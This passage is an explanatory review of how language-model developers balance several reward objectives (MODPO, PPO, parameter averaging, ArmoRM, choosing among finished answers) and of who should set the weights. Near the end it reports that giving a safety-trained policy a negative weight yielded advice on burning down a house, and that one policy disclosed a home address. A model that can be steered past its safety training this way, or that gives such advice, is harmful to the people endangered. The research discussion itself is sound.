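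One of their examples shows why a higher score can be misleading. The question is "Who has the highest goals in world football?" With all the weight on overall preference, the policy copies three long sentences about the Czech-Austrian striker Josef Bican from the passages, then runs out of space partway through a sentence about Mia Hamm. With a weight of 0.9 on relevance, it gives three short sentences that are much easier to read but name both Bican and the Iranian player Ali Daei as the man with the most international goals. The passages give that record only to Daei. As in Wu and colleagues' short setting, greater relevance came with a factual error.

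#### Results with three rewards

Zhou and colleagues then combined all three error types without the preference reward, using weights in steps of one third. MODPO needs pairs of answers in which one is marked as preferred, so they chose the preferred answer at random. With random labels, the loss is lowest when the policy implies that both answers in a pair are equally likely to win. This happens when β × Δ equals the weighted difference in the error-type scores, which is also the condition for the ideal policy.

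MODPO again gave better trade-offs than PPO. But Zhou and colleagues noticed that a policy can raise both factuality and completeness by copying the passages, so the three rewards might represent only two separate goals. When they replaced the completeness reward with one for overall preference, MODPO still led by a large margin. The copying is also consistent with Xie and colleagues' finding that separately trained policies had difficulty trading factuality for completeness, or the reverse.

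#### Choosing among finished answers

Zhou and colleagues also tried the simplest way to change the balance: having the model generate several answers and returning the one with the highest weighted score. With 12 answers per question, this method scored far above both MODPO and PPO. They left it out of the main comparison because the same reward models both chose and graded the answers, which gives it an unfair advantage.

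The method is still useful to developers because it needs no further training of the policy and the weights can change with every question. However, the policy has to write 12 times as much, and the answers then have to be scored. The method also relies heavily on the reward models. Wu and colleagues' relevance model misclassified about 30% of sub-sentences, so the highest-scoring of 12 answers may rank first because of such a mistake.

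### How far the results extend

The evidence is strongest for policies with about 7 billion parameters. The largest models in these experiments, Shi and colleagues' 13-billion-parameter models, were combined at only three weightings. On balance, parameter averaging is the least reliable of the methods. It did about as well as retraining in its original study, but worse than retraining in Yang and colleagues' tests and worse than combined predictions in Shi and colleagues' tests. Zhou and colleagues also found it consistently worse than MODPO when they averaged DPO-trained policies for helpfulness and harmlessness.

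Averaging and combined predictions both need another trained policy for each new reward. A policy that is given the balance in its prompt needs only a slightly longer prompt and data scored for the new reward. However, it must learn every combination during training, and none of the tests described here gave such a policy more than three rewards to balance.

### Who should set the weights?

If the developer sets the weights before training, every user gets the same balance. Wang, Lin and colleagues describe three users, two who prefer a longer answer and one who prefers a shorter one. A single reward model fitted to all their choices will favour the longer answer, and the third user has no way to change this. Rame and colleagues add that fixed weights leave engineers to make trade-offs that other people may reasonably make differently.

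#### Weights chosen for each prompt

The right balance also depends on the question. *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts* (2024) introduces ArmoRM, a reward model in which a small *gating network* reads the prompt and sets the weights:

$$R(x,y)=\sum_k g_k(x)\,R_k(x,y)$$

ArmoRM's 19 scores come from a single layer on top of an existing 8-billion-parameter reward model, whose parameters stay fixed. The weight on each score, *g<sub>k</sub>*(*x*), depends on the prompt *x* but not on the answer *y*, so all answers to one prompt get the same weights.

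Such a network might help with questions like the one about the Costa Concordia by reducing the weight on completeness when the passages lack the answer, but nobody has shown that ArmoRM does this.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 out of 100 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. It scored 96.9 on ordinary conversation and 76.8 on a harder set. These results show it predicts general preferences well. However, it uses the same weights for two people who type the same prompt, even if one wants a summary and the other wants every detail.

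Developers can use ArmoRM without training a policy on it. *Zero-Shot Privacy-Aware Text Rewriting via Iterative Tree Search* (2025) uses ArmoRM's score to choose among candidate rewrites of a text that contains private information. A developer who does train a policy on ArmoRM has to account for the scale of its scores. *reward-lens* (2026), a study of what happens inside reward models, found that ArmoRM's scores for two answers typically differed by 0.02 to 0.10, while those of another 8-billion-parameter reward model differed by 4 to 10. Replacing one model with the other while keeping the same β would make the KL penalty far too strong or far too weak.

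#### Weights chosen by users

Changing a weight usually moves the corresponding automatic score in the expected direction, but this does not show that people can use weights to get what they want. In all the experiments on blending, decoding, prompting and MODPO, the researchers chose the weights from a list and used automatic models to score the answers. They did not ask people to state their own weights and judge the results.

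Adjusting the balance after training is likely to be difficult. The number 0.5 means something different in each method. In parameter averaging it is the midpoint between two policies, in Rewards-in-Context it requests the maximum on both of two rewards, and in Wu and colleagues' method its effect depends on how many segments an answer has. Small changes can also have large effects, as when Wu and colleagues changed the relevance weight by 0.1. A weighted sum cannot express every human preference, as Rame and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues both acknowledge. For example, a reader who wants the shortest answer that contains nothing false is setting a threshold for accuracy.

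Users may find it easier to choose between answers than to choose numbers. Rame and colleagues' procedure already allows for this, because it tries several values of λ on sample questions and keeps the one that best satisfies the user's own reward. A product using blended policies could show someone answers to the same few questions at five settings and save the setting they like best, without further training.

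#### Limits on what users can change

Letting users set the weights can be risky. Shi and colleagues trained one policy for better answers and another for safer ones, then gave the safer policy a negative weight. As the weights went from 1 and 0 to 5 and −4, the harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, while the helpfulness score barely changed. Neither policy was trained to be harmful, but the combination gave enthusiastic advice on how to burn down a house. Yang and colleagues warn that a malicious user could similarly request a harmful score in a prompt, and they recommend additional checks and filters.

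Restricting weights to positive values helps, but it may not be enough. When asked for the US Secretary of State's home address, Zhou and colleagues' policy gave one when all the weight was on helpfulness, but refused when harmlessness had a weight of 0.9.

Rame and colleagues support "personalization within bounds", in which users can choose only among blends of carefully inspected policies. They also worry that personal settings could reinforce people's biases and narrow the information they see.

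Factuality is a strong candidate for a fixed limit. Readers who find an answer too long can ask for a shorter one, but they often cannot tell when an answer is false, because they don't already know the correct one. A low weight on factuality also has little direct benefit for them, though they might want the extra detail that comes with it. Some experts may reasonably accept more errors in exchange for a fuller list of leads to check, and a developer could offer that as a separate, clearly labelled setting.

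However, fixing the factuality weight would not keep factuality constant. Wu and colleagues left it at 0.5 in all three settings, and the factuality score still ranged from 0.760 to 0.860 as they changed the weight on relevance. A developer who wants to protect accuracy therefore has to measure it at every setting users can choose and remove any setting that scores below a minimum. With a minimum of 0.80, users could choose between the medium and long settings, but the short one would need more work before the developer could offer it.
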